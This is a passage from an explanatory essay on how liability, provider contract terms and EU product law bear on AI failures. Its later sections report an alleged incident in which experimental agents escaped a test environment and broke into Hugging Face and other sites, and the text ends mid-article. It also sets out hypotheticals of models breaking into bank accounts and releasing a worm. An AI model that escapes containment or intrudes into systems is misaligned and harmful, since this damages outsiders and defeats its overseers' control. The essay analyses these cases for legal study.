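# Legal Liability, Self-Hosting and Technical Guarantees as Substitutes in AI Assurance

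## The three protections and the failures they are meant to prevent

AI assurance means justified grounds for relying on an AI system, including redress if the system fails. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, uses the term more narrowly, for evaluation by an independent party. Its paper *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* traces the demand for such evaluation to regulation, liability or market expectations. Someone deciding whether to trust a system can also consider three protections other than an evaluator's report. With legal liability, a court might make another party pay if things go wrong. With self-hosting, the user runs the system personally. With technical guarantees, mathematics and hardware might prove something about the system.

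### A clinic with two offers

A clinic with a dozen doctors might want a language model to summarize patient records and draft letters to specialists. It could rent a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current ability, and send each record over the internet to computers that the model's maker runs. Or it could download an open-weight model, whose parameters the maker has published for anyone to copy, and run it on a server in a locked room at the clinic.

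The developer is the organization that trained the model. The host is whoever runs it, on owned or rented computers. The deployer is the organization that uses it in a product or service, which is the clinic under either offer. The user is whoever relies on the output, which includes both the doctor who signs the letter and the clinic, because it is responsible for her work. If the clinic rents, the developer is also the host. If the clinic buys the server, it is the host, deployer and user, and the developer may not know that the clinic exists.

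An outsider is someone the system harms who has no contract with its developer, host or deployer. For example, a model's summary might leave out the warning that a patient's new medicine causes drowsiness, and she might then knock down a cyclist on her way home from the clinic. The cyclist is an outsider. The patient is not quite one, because she pays the clinic and so has a contract with the deployer.

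After someone is hurt, liability shifts the cost, through a court or a settlement, from that person to a party that helped cause the harm. Self-hosting lets the clinic decide who can log in, which version of the model runs and when to replace it, but the clinic also takes on the work that the developer's engineers used to do. A technical guarantee rules something out beforehand. For instance, a chip can sign a statement about which software it has loaded, or a mathematical proof can establish that a program never does some precisely described thing. The guarantee covers only what was signed or proved, so proof that a particular model wrote a summary does not show that the summary is right.

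This is a stricter idea of proof than the usual one in policy writing. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) holds that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) refers mostly to certification, where an independent body checks a system against criteria set in advance. Certification provides evidence that is often good, but it does not make the failure impossible.

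Liability can arise from contract or tort. When the clinic and the developer agree to a contract, either can sue if the other breaks its terms. The contract may also include a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other. Tort liability needs no agreement. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit that duty, but the cyclist may still have a claim against a developer whose terms of service she has never seen.

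Under a negligence rule, she would have to show that a failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, whereas strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States at present. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. If it is, some stricter doctrines would also apply.

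### Six failures

The three protections are easiest to compare against a fixed list of things that go wrong.

1. Wrong model: the system that answers is not the one promised. The clinic pays for the developer's best model, and at busy hours the host quietly sends its requests to a cheaper one.
2. Exposed data: someone sees or keeps data they should not. An engineer at the host, chasing a fault, reads patient records that the host had undertaken to delete.
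3. Changed or withdrawn service: the provider alters the model or cuts off access. After an overnight update the summaries no longer put allergies at the top, where the doctors have learned to look.
4. Costly error: a wrong output or action costs the user money or health. The model writes 50 milligrams where the record has 5, and the clinic has to compensate the patient.
5. Harm to outsiders: people who never agreed to rely on the system suffer injury or loss. A user tells a model to make money, and it does so by breaking into strangers' bank accounts.
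6. Uncompensable harm: the harm is too large for anyone responsible to pay for. A model under test writes a computer worm, the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines, and the damage exceeds everything the developer owns.

The bank account and worm examples adapt hypothetical cases from van der Merwe and colleagues. One event can be more than one kind of failure. The missing line about drowsiness harms an outsider, the cyclist, and is also a costly error for the clinic if the patient sues. Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Everyone at the clinic knows about a withdrawn service the same morning, but a wrong model or exposed data may go unnoticed for years, and nobody will sue over it until they notice.

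### How liability makes a firm careful

A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists have a standard way of working out how strong that reason is. Society as a whole, in their account, wants to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x)L

Here x is spending on care, which for a developer means such things as testing and monitoring. L is the loss if harm occurs. The chance that it occurs, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. The sum is lowest where one more dollar of care would cut the expected loss, p(x)L, by exactly one dollar. The firm, looking only to its own costs, minimizes something different:

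x + p(x)·q·min(L, A)

Here q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the firm and wins a judgment, and A is the amount the firm can pay. The term min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A, because a court cannot collect more than the firm can pay. A firm that cannot pay is called "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000.

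Both sums come from the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, who used different letters. In his *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), q is only the chance that the victim sues. With AI it makes sense to read q more broadly, because so much can fail before and after the victim sues. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention that if a criminal steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

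Shavell's model does not include contracts, but a liability cap is easy to add. A customer who has accepted a cap C can collect at most C, so the last term becomes min(L, A, C) for harm to that customer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these terms matter. Suppose the possible loss is $10 million, the firm can pay it, and p(x) = 1/(1 + x), with x in thousands of dollars. This curve was chosen only because it makes the arithmetic easy.

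| What the firm pays after a $10 million harm | Care it chooses | Chance of harm | Care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full loss, every time (q = 1) | $99,000 | 1% | $199,000 |
| The full loss, one time in four (q = 1/4) | $49,000 | 2% | $249,000 |
| A capped $100,000, one time in four | $4,000 | 20% | $2,004,000 |

Poor odds of a successful suit halve the firm's care, at a fairly modest total cost to everyone involved. The liability cap does far more damage. Real firms have other reasons to take care, such as keeping their customers, and a clinic that accepts a cap may get a lower price in return and spend the savings on checking summaries by hand. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) makes the general point that parties who can bargain easily may reach a sensible arrangement whatever the legal rule. The cyclist cannot bargain with the developer, because she has no idea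 that it will injure her.

The firm's calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so its costs jump if it falls short of that standard, which can work in the victim's favor. Suppose a court would regard $99,000 as reasonable care in the example, and victims win one time in four. A firm that skimps does best by spending $49,000 on care and expecting to pay $50,000 in damages, for a total of $99,000, the same as full compliance. If the victims' odds are even slightly better, compliance is cheaper. Under strict liability at the same odds, the firm would spend only about half as much on care. But negligence requires the court to know what reasonable care was, and there is little case law to guide it on general-purpose models.

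### Lawsuits or rules set in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for deciding when a society should rely on the threat of lawsuits and when it should tell firms beforehand what to do.

The case for liability depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If firms understand their own risks and costs better than officials do, they can be left to choose their precautions and pay for the harm they cause. Developers surely know more about their models than any regulator, which seems to favor liability. But Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, which society depends heavily on them to do. If Ramakrishnan is right, liability reduces the knowledge that was the reason for relying on it.

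The formula also accounts for whether a firm that causes harm can pay for it and whether it might escape suit. The firm may never be sued if the harm is hard to trace or if many people each bear a small part of it. A rule set in advance has an advantage when the firm cannot pay or might escape suit, because it binds the firm before any harm occurs.

The fourth is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only after harm has occurred, while a system of rules costs money all the time. This favors liability when harms are rare, although a rule can be cheap to enforce if breaches are easy to spot.

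Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. The clinic's wrong dose looks like an ordinary accident, but the escaped worm looks much more like the kind of hazard a chemical plant poses. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that if society had to choose one instrument for frontier AI, it should probably choose regulation. They would have tort law fill the gap until regulation arrives and supplement it afterwards.

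Shavell was comparing lawsuits with safety rules, but the same considerations apply to the other protections. A technical guarantee resembles a safety rule in that it takes effect before the harm, so it doesn't depend on the developer being able to pay damages or the victim finding a lawyer. But someone must know in advance what to rule out, and the cost often recurs with every answer the model gives, harmful or not. Self-hosting gives decisions to a party that knows far more than the developer about its own patients and records but far less about the model.

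### Substitutes and complements

Two protections are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. If a clinic's records never leave the building, an outside host's promise to delete them adds little, so self-hosting is a substitute for that promise as a protection against data exposure.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) write in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that economists long regarded safety rules and liability as substitutes. The paper shows that negligence liability alone gives inefficient results under uncertainty, and that safety rules can correct this. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* similarly finds that the best policy may combine the two when money only partly compensates the victim, as in cases of death or serious injury.

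Protections that work best in combination can still be substitutes rather than complements in the strict sense, because more of one can reduce the need for the other. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safer ones and has to set one standard for all. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed that standard, so the regulator can set it lower. Society still uses both, but in the extreme case where every victim sues and every firm can pay, the best standard is zero.

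Whether a technical guarantee and liability are complements or substitutes can also depend on whether one measures redress or prevention. Suppose a guarantee gives the clinic conclusive evidence of which model produced a harmful letter, raising q from 1/4 to 1. In the earlier example, this raises the clinic's expected recovery after a $10 million loss by $7.5 million if liability is uncapped, but by only $75,000 if it is capped at $100,000. The two are complements for redress because the guarantee adds more when liability is stronger. However, the better evidence also reduces the chance of harm, from 20% to 10% with the cap and from 2% to 1% without it. Since this reduction is larger when liability is weaker, the two are substitutes for prevention.

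## What a contract with an AI provider promises and excludes

If the clinic rents a model, what it can recover after a failure depends mostly on the provider's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement are similar but differ in some important ways. Some of OpenAI's clauses may have changed since then, because its current version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

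### Warranties and disclaimers

A warranty is a promise that a product has certain qualities, and a disclaimer withdraws promises that the law might otherwise imply in a sale. Anthropic warrants little more than that it has the authority to sign. It supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". OpenAI went a little further and warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". A customer would therefore have a claim if a documented feature did not work, but probably not if the model wrote a wrong dose in a letter, because OpenAI also disclaimed any guarantee of accurate output.

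OpenAI and Anthropic both leave customers to check the model's output. OpenAI's customers were "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Anthropic's customers must decide where a human should review the output, and must warn their own users to verify factual statements independently. A clinic that sends out letters written by the model without reading them would have little ground for complaint under either agreement.

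### The cap and the excluded losses

Under both agreements, a customer can generally recover no more than it paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year and one bad output costs it $4 million. Even if the company proves that the provider was at fault, it can collect at most $60,000, or 1.5% of its loss. If it signed up only three months ago and has paid $15,000, it can collect at most that amount, or 0.375% of its loss.

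The company may collect much less than that, because both providers also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If $3.98 million of the loss is profit from a deal that fell through, the company can claim at most the other $20,000. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying substitute services, so a clinic that hires typists during an outage cannot recover their wages from Anthropic.

OpenAI's liability cap did not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, and it covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, though only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs Anthropic's agreements with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud. OpenAI also let customers claim indirect losses after a breach of security or confidentiality, but the total was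 still limited to twelve months' fees. A hospital whose records leaked could therefore claim for more kinds of damage, but it could not collect more than that limit unless it showed gross negligence or willful misconduct.

The cap is C in the formula for the provider's own costs, x + p(x)·q·min(L, A, C). Here the loss, L, is $4 million, C is $60,000, and A, the amount the provider can pay, is far larger than either. The provider therefore expects to pay $60,000 for a proven failure whether the error costs $4 million or $40 million, so liability to this customer gives it no reason to work harder to prevent the worse error.

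If p(x) = 1/(1 + x), as in the earlier example, and the customer always wins (q = 1), the provider would spend about $62,000 on care without the cap and about $7,000 with it. The cap would raise the chance of harm from 1.6% to 12.9%. A provider with thousands of such customers would spend far more in total, since one improvement to a model protects all of them, but the cap would reduce its spending in roughly the same proportion. The cap also depends on the customer's bill, which may have little to do with the danger. A pharmacy that sends a few short questions about drug interactions pays very little, so its cap is very low.

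### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to bear the cost of a third party's claim against someone else. Anthropic will defend a customer and pay any judgment if someone alleges that the customer's paid use of the service or its outputs infringed their intellectual property. This includes claims about Anthropic's training data. OpenAI's main agreement covered claims that the service itself infringed, and its *Service Terms* extend the protection to outputs for Enterprise customers. Both companies exclude some claims, such as those arising from the customer's own inputs. Anthropic also excludes trademark claims over outputs used in trade.

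The cap does not apply to these indemnities. Anthropic would normally pay the full cost of the clinic's defense if one of the clinic's letters reproduced a page of a copyrighted textbook. For a letter that gave the wrong dose, the clinic would probably recover nothing, and at most a year's fees.

Treating the two mistakes differently makes some sense. Only the developer knows what it trained on, and one ruling about training data could affect all its customers, so the developer is the natural party to fight the case. A dosing error depends partly on what the clinic asked and whether anyone checked the answer.

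Customers give indemnities too, and these are also outside the cap. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they submit or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's customers accepted a broader duty to cover any third-party claim related to their applications or content. A small firm that builds a product on a rented model could owe the provider far more than the provider could owe it for a bad answer.

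### Data, model changes and suspension

Business customers get a clear promise about training. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", and OpenAI promised not to use such content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agreed. The clinic would need to sign OpenAI's healthcare addendum before sending any patient records.

Both companies' agreements let them disclose data when the law requires it, such as under a court order, so data can reach third parties without any breach of contract. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *You're Not Outsourcing Infrastructure. You're Outsourcing Capability* describes a January 2026 order in a copyright case that compelled OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs.

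Customers have less protection when the model changes. OpenAI agreed to email customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, had to give 30 days' notice, and had no right to keep the old version. An update that moved allergies from the top of each summary to the bottom might not have required even an email, since the service could still do everything it did before. Anthropic's commercial terms give customers 30 days' warning of most changes to the terms, but give no equivalent right for changes to a model.

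Anthropic can suspend a customer for several reasons, including an attack on the service, a violation by any of the customer's users, or if serving the customer would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". It accepts no liability for the consequences of suspension, and it can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI could suspend a customer only for a legal requirement, a violation by the customer or a security emergency. Its agreement had no general right to terminate for convenience, so a customer with a one-year order had more assurance of keeping the service for that year.

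### Promises the customer cannot check

A customer can enforce a promise only if it finds out that the provider has broken it. Suppose a provider saves $10,000 a year by sending one customer's requests to a cheaper model at busy hours, and the customer's provable loss is also $10,000. Contract damages normally cover only the customer's loss, so the provider would owe $10,000 if caught. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the provider expects to pay $2,000 and come out $8,000 ahead. Damages would have to exceed $50,000 to make the swap unprofitable at those odds.

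Removing the cap would not help here, because the loss is already below it. A fraud claim might bring punitive damages, but the customer would still have to discover the fraud, which is hard to do from the answers alone. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a run of poor summaries is weak evidence of which model wrote them. A promise not to train on the customer's data is even harder to check, because the customer cannot see what happens inside the provider's systems.

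Audit rights could help customers discover a breach of contract. OpenAI agreed to give customers its latest independent audit reports on request, at most once a year. Those audits examined the company's security policies and controls, so the reports are useful evidence about data exposure but do not establish which model answered a given request. Anthropic's commercial terms have no audit clause. However, both companies cover personal data in a separate addendum, and European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another to allow audits. Technical methods can reveal some breaches that an annual audit would miss.

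Unmitigated Risk argues that a provider may promise not to change a model without notice, but with self-hosting, "Ownership means they can't." This is persuasive when the customer holds the model's weights, but less so when the customer keeps updating the model from the same supplier.

If a provider withdraws its service, the customer may have no breach to sue over, because the provider has usually reserved the right to suspend access.

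### Consumer terms

Individual users get less protection than business customers. OpenAI's consumer terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past twelve months, according to ConductAtlas. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone on the free version at most $100. The terms also let OpenAI train on a user's conversations unless the user opts out, as ConductAtlas notes, whereas its business customers had to opt in. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal account therefore loses the default protection against training that the clinic's business account would have provided.

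Consumers can sometimes rely on the law when the contract does not protect them. Many countries refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the European Union's new product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract clause against an injured person.

### The deployer in the middle

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

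Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had carelessly made a false statement on which Moffatt reasonably relied. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is an ordinary application of negligence law to a company's own website.

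No supplier took part in the case. Suppose an airline builds a similar chatbot on a provider's frontier model, and 10,000 passengers win similar awards. The airline owes $6.5 million and tries to recover it from the provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, it would have had almost no claim, because OpenAI disclaimed accuracy and made the airline solely responsible for using the outputs. If the passengers had also sued OpenAI, the airline would probably have had to pay for OpenAI's defense, because the claims related to the airline's own application. Anthropic's indemnity would not help the airline either, because it covers only intellectual property. If the airline could sue for some other breach, the cap would limit its damages.

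The airline could have tested the chatbot against its own fare rules, which the provider had never seen, so this arrangement is less unfair to the airline than it may sound. It is harder to defend if the chatbot passed those tests and then began to make mistakes after an update the airline could not refuse.

Bank customers who use AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, are now in a similar position. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who deploys an agent on the bank's systems "responsible for any actions or errors" that result if the agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The clause concerns agents that customers bring to the bank. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank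 still supports data sharing that customers authorize through approved intermediaries.

Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, also make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. Citi and Bank of America have warned customers that they could be liable (*JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

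JPMorgan's terms preserve the bank's legal duties to its clients. In the United States, federal rules limit what consumers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem quickly. But the rules generally do not protect a customer who gave their login to the person who made the transfer, and it is unsettled how that exception applies to software. If it does apply, a customer whose agent sends $9,000 to the wrong account could have no claim against the bank. If the agent ran on the $20-a-month OpenAI subscription, OpenAI would owe at most $240.

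### Are the caps reasonable?

Providers have a serious argument for capping their liability. They sell the same service to people who write birthday cards and people who calculate doses, and often cannot tell them apart. Suppose that nine customers in ten face an expected loss of $400 a year from the model's errors and the tenth faces $80,000. A provider that covered everyone in full would have to add the average, $8,360, to each customer's annual bill. Most customers would prefer the cap and a lower price to paying $8,360 for protection worth $400 to them. Full cover would also give the riskiest customers less reason to check the model's output. Anthropic calls its limits an "essential basis of the bargain", which is probably a fair description for a customer with good lawyers and its own insurance.

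It describes the clinic's position less well. The clinic accepts the terms by clicking a button and cannot realistically negotiate a higher cap for a higher price. The provider knows far more than the clinic about how often the model makes mistakes, so the clinic cannot easily judge whether the discount is worth the risk. If its malpractice insurer excludes AI errors, it may not find affordable cover elsewhere. Large buyers can push back. JPMorgan Chase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026) is a letter in which the bank tells its AI suppliers what they must ensure under new transparency laws. A frontier developer would have little reason to comply with the same letter from a clinic with a dozen doctors.

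The argument for caps also depends on the customer having some control over the risk. A low cap on dosing errors is at least defensible because the clinic can have a doctor read every letter. But the clinic cannot stop an engineer at the host from reading its records, or the host from substituting a cheaper model. For those failures, a higher cap would cost careful customers little and make the party that can prevent the harm pay for it.

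## How tort and product liability reach harm to outsiders

A provider's disclaimers and liability cap apply only to customers who accepted them. An outsider can therefore sue for her whole loss, but only if tort law gives her a claim. A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a hard case for tort law because OpenAI was still testing the models that caused the harm.

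### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running experimental models in a research environment that should have contained them. Agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

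Hugging Face was one of several victims. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, which stores code that many applications use; the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; and DseWiki, a German site. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and California says some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

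In the formula for a developer's costs, q is the chance that someone traces a harm to the developer and wins a judgment. Here the tracing depended on the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company, whereas a volunteer-run wiki might never have noticed the intruders. Suppose a typical victim has a 50% chance of noticing an attack, then a 50% chance of tracing it to the right developer, and then a 50% chance of winning in court. That makes q one in eight. With the $10 million loss and the curve from the earlier example, the developer would spend about $34,000 on care instead of $99,000, and the chance of harm would rise from 1% to 2.8%.

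### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law recognizes. Hugging Face would have to show this if it sued OpenAI for negligence.

The risk to outsiders seems to have been foreseeable, which helps establish a duty of care. California alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Duty also depends on the kind of loss, however. American courts readily recognize a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but they recognize a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The owner of a server wrecked in an attack has an ordinary property claim, but if the owner only has to pay engineers for a month of investigation and cleanup, a court might treat their wages as purely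 financial loss.

A person who hacked Hugging Face would be liable for an intentional tort, but nobody can sue an AI agent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole" and gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. To close the gap, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to guard against AI agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Breaking into someone's computers is a crime, so such a duty could let Hugging Face recover its cleanup costs.

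Breach depends on what reasonable care required. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out protections while it experiments with its models, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Those facts, if true, would help Hugging Face a great deal. But most of the evidence is on OpenAI's computers, and few people outside the large developers know how securely a test environment can be sealed. OpenAI might answer that its precautions were normal for the industry, which would count in its favor but not settle the matter. In a 1932 American case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault.

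Hugging Face would also have to show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose its best argument is that OpenAI should have monitored the agents more closely, which would have stopped 40% of such attacks. That is less than an even chance, so this claim and every similar one would fail, even though closer monitoring would have prevented many of the attacks. A victim who cannot tell whose agent attacked it would also lose if three developers were equally likely to be responsible, because the chance for each is only a third.

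A recent California statute, which Ramakrishnan cites, prevents a defendant from arguing in its defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would presumably fail there too.

Damage can be hard to prove even when everything else is clear. If an agent reads an employee's birth date and address, the employee may be unable to prove damage until someone misuses that information, which could happen years later or never.

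### California's suit

A state can avoid several of these difficulties. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a clean river or, California argues, the safety of internet-connected computers. The state also sued under its Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI misled users and the public about how carefully it tested its models. To win these claims, California would not have to prove what the attack cost Hugging Face.

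California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up related profits. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, the penalties would be about $200,000. If the court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million people who saw it, they would be $2.5 billion. The state has not asked for damages on Hugging Face's behalf, so a victory might make OpenAI more careful without compensating Hugging Face for the cleanup.

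OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Whether other labs have the same problem is relevant to what care was reasonable, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI told the public the truth about its own testing.

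California's experience also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. The state's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A coalition of attorneys general is also pressing OpenAI for more openness (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A private claimant can demand documents once a suit is under way, but she has to pay lawyers to contest each redaction.

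Florida took a broader approach when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on June 1, 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The state's Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Lawyers often plead several theories when they don't know which one a court will accept.

### Three standards of liability

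Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is an old rule that makes people who do things like blasting with dynamite pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. In most American states, it applies only to activities that are uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them, so a gun shop is not strictly liable for a customer's crime.

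That distinction would protect a developer whose customer misuses a model, but not OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. However, if Hugging Face showed that a properly sealed test environment would have stopped the attack, it would weaken its own argument that such testing is dangerous even with reasonable care. The same evidence would strengthen a negligence claim.

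Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product. It is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the rest, such as a cracked bottle. A model's harmful tendencies are normally in every copy, so a claimant would usually have to allege a defective design. Many courts then ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, which is easier for the claimant.

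Whether an AI model counts as a product is still an open question in the United States. The first court to rule on it, a federal court in Florida, accepted in 2025 that product liability could apply to a chatbot app, and the parties later settled. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so even if other courts agree, it would leave out internal testing, stolen models and many open-weight releases.

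The standards give quite different results for Hugging Face and for the cyclist whom a drowsy patient knocked down after the clinic's model left out a warning.

| Standard | What the claimant must prove, besides causation and damage | Hugging Face | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care | Plausible, if the law covers the kind of loss | Plausible against the clinic, harder against the developer |
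| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon and very risky even with reasonable care | Untested, and weaker if better containment would have worked | Very unlikely, because summarizing records is not that dangerous |
| Product liability | The product was defective | Unlikely, because OpenAI was still testing the models | Possible, if the court treats the model as a product |

### The new European rules

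The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, but this will soon matter less because developers replace their models so often.

If the clinic were in Lyon, the cyclist could claim against the manufacturer of the summarizing software without proving that anyone was careless. She would need to show that the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Any company that puts its own name on the product counts as a manufacturer, so a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand is liable, as ActuIA notes. The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the cyclist could collect the full amount from either company, and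 the two would have to settle their shares between themselves.

She would also have help proving her claim. Once she presents enough facts to make it plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that one is likely but proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

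The manufacturer cannot use a contract clause against an injured outsider, so a liability cap of twelve months' fees would not affect her claim. The cap might still determine how two companies split the cost.

The directive limits its strict liability by excusing a manufacturer if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defense could matter a great deal for behavior that nobody knows how to predict. But the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to look for it.

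Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, so a clinic that runs a hobbyist's model may have no manufacturer to sue. Software supplied in the course of business is not exempt, even if it is free. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is also liable for defects in that software.

Liability can also pass to whoever changes the model. Suppose a firm takes an open-weight chatbot, retrains it to read X-rays and sells the result. If the retraining creates a new hazard, and the original developer neither controlled nor foresaw the retraining, the firm legally becomes the manufacturer. It can still defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part of the model the retraining did not affect, but this may be very hard with a neural network, since retraining can alter any part of it.

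The directive's biggest limitation is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. The cyclist can recover for her broken arm, the wages she loses while it heals, and her bicycle, unless she uses the bicycle only for work. Someone whose savings vanish after an agent breaks into a bank account has no claim under these rules, because they have lost only money. Hugging Face would have no claim either, because it is a company.

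A separate measure, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped Hugging Face by making it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in ordinary fault-based claims, including claims by companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving agents have since sharpened the debate over who is responsible, including for harm during testing.

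*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over AI liability in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. However, parts of that act are not yet in force, and it mostly tells companies what to do and does not give victims a right to compensation. Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

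Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as goods or electricity. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is consulting on whether product liability needs to change for digital products, including AI.

### Negligence or strict liability

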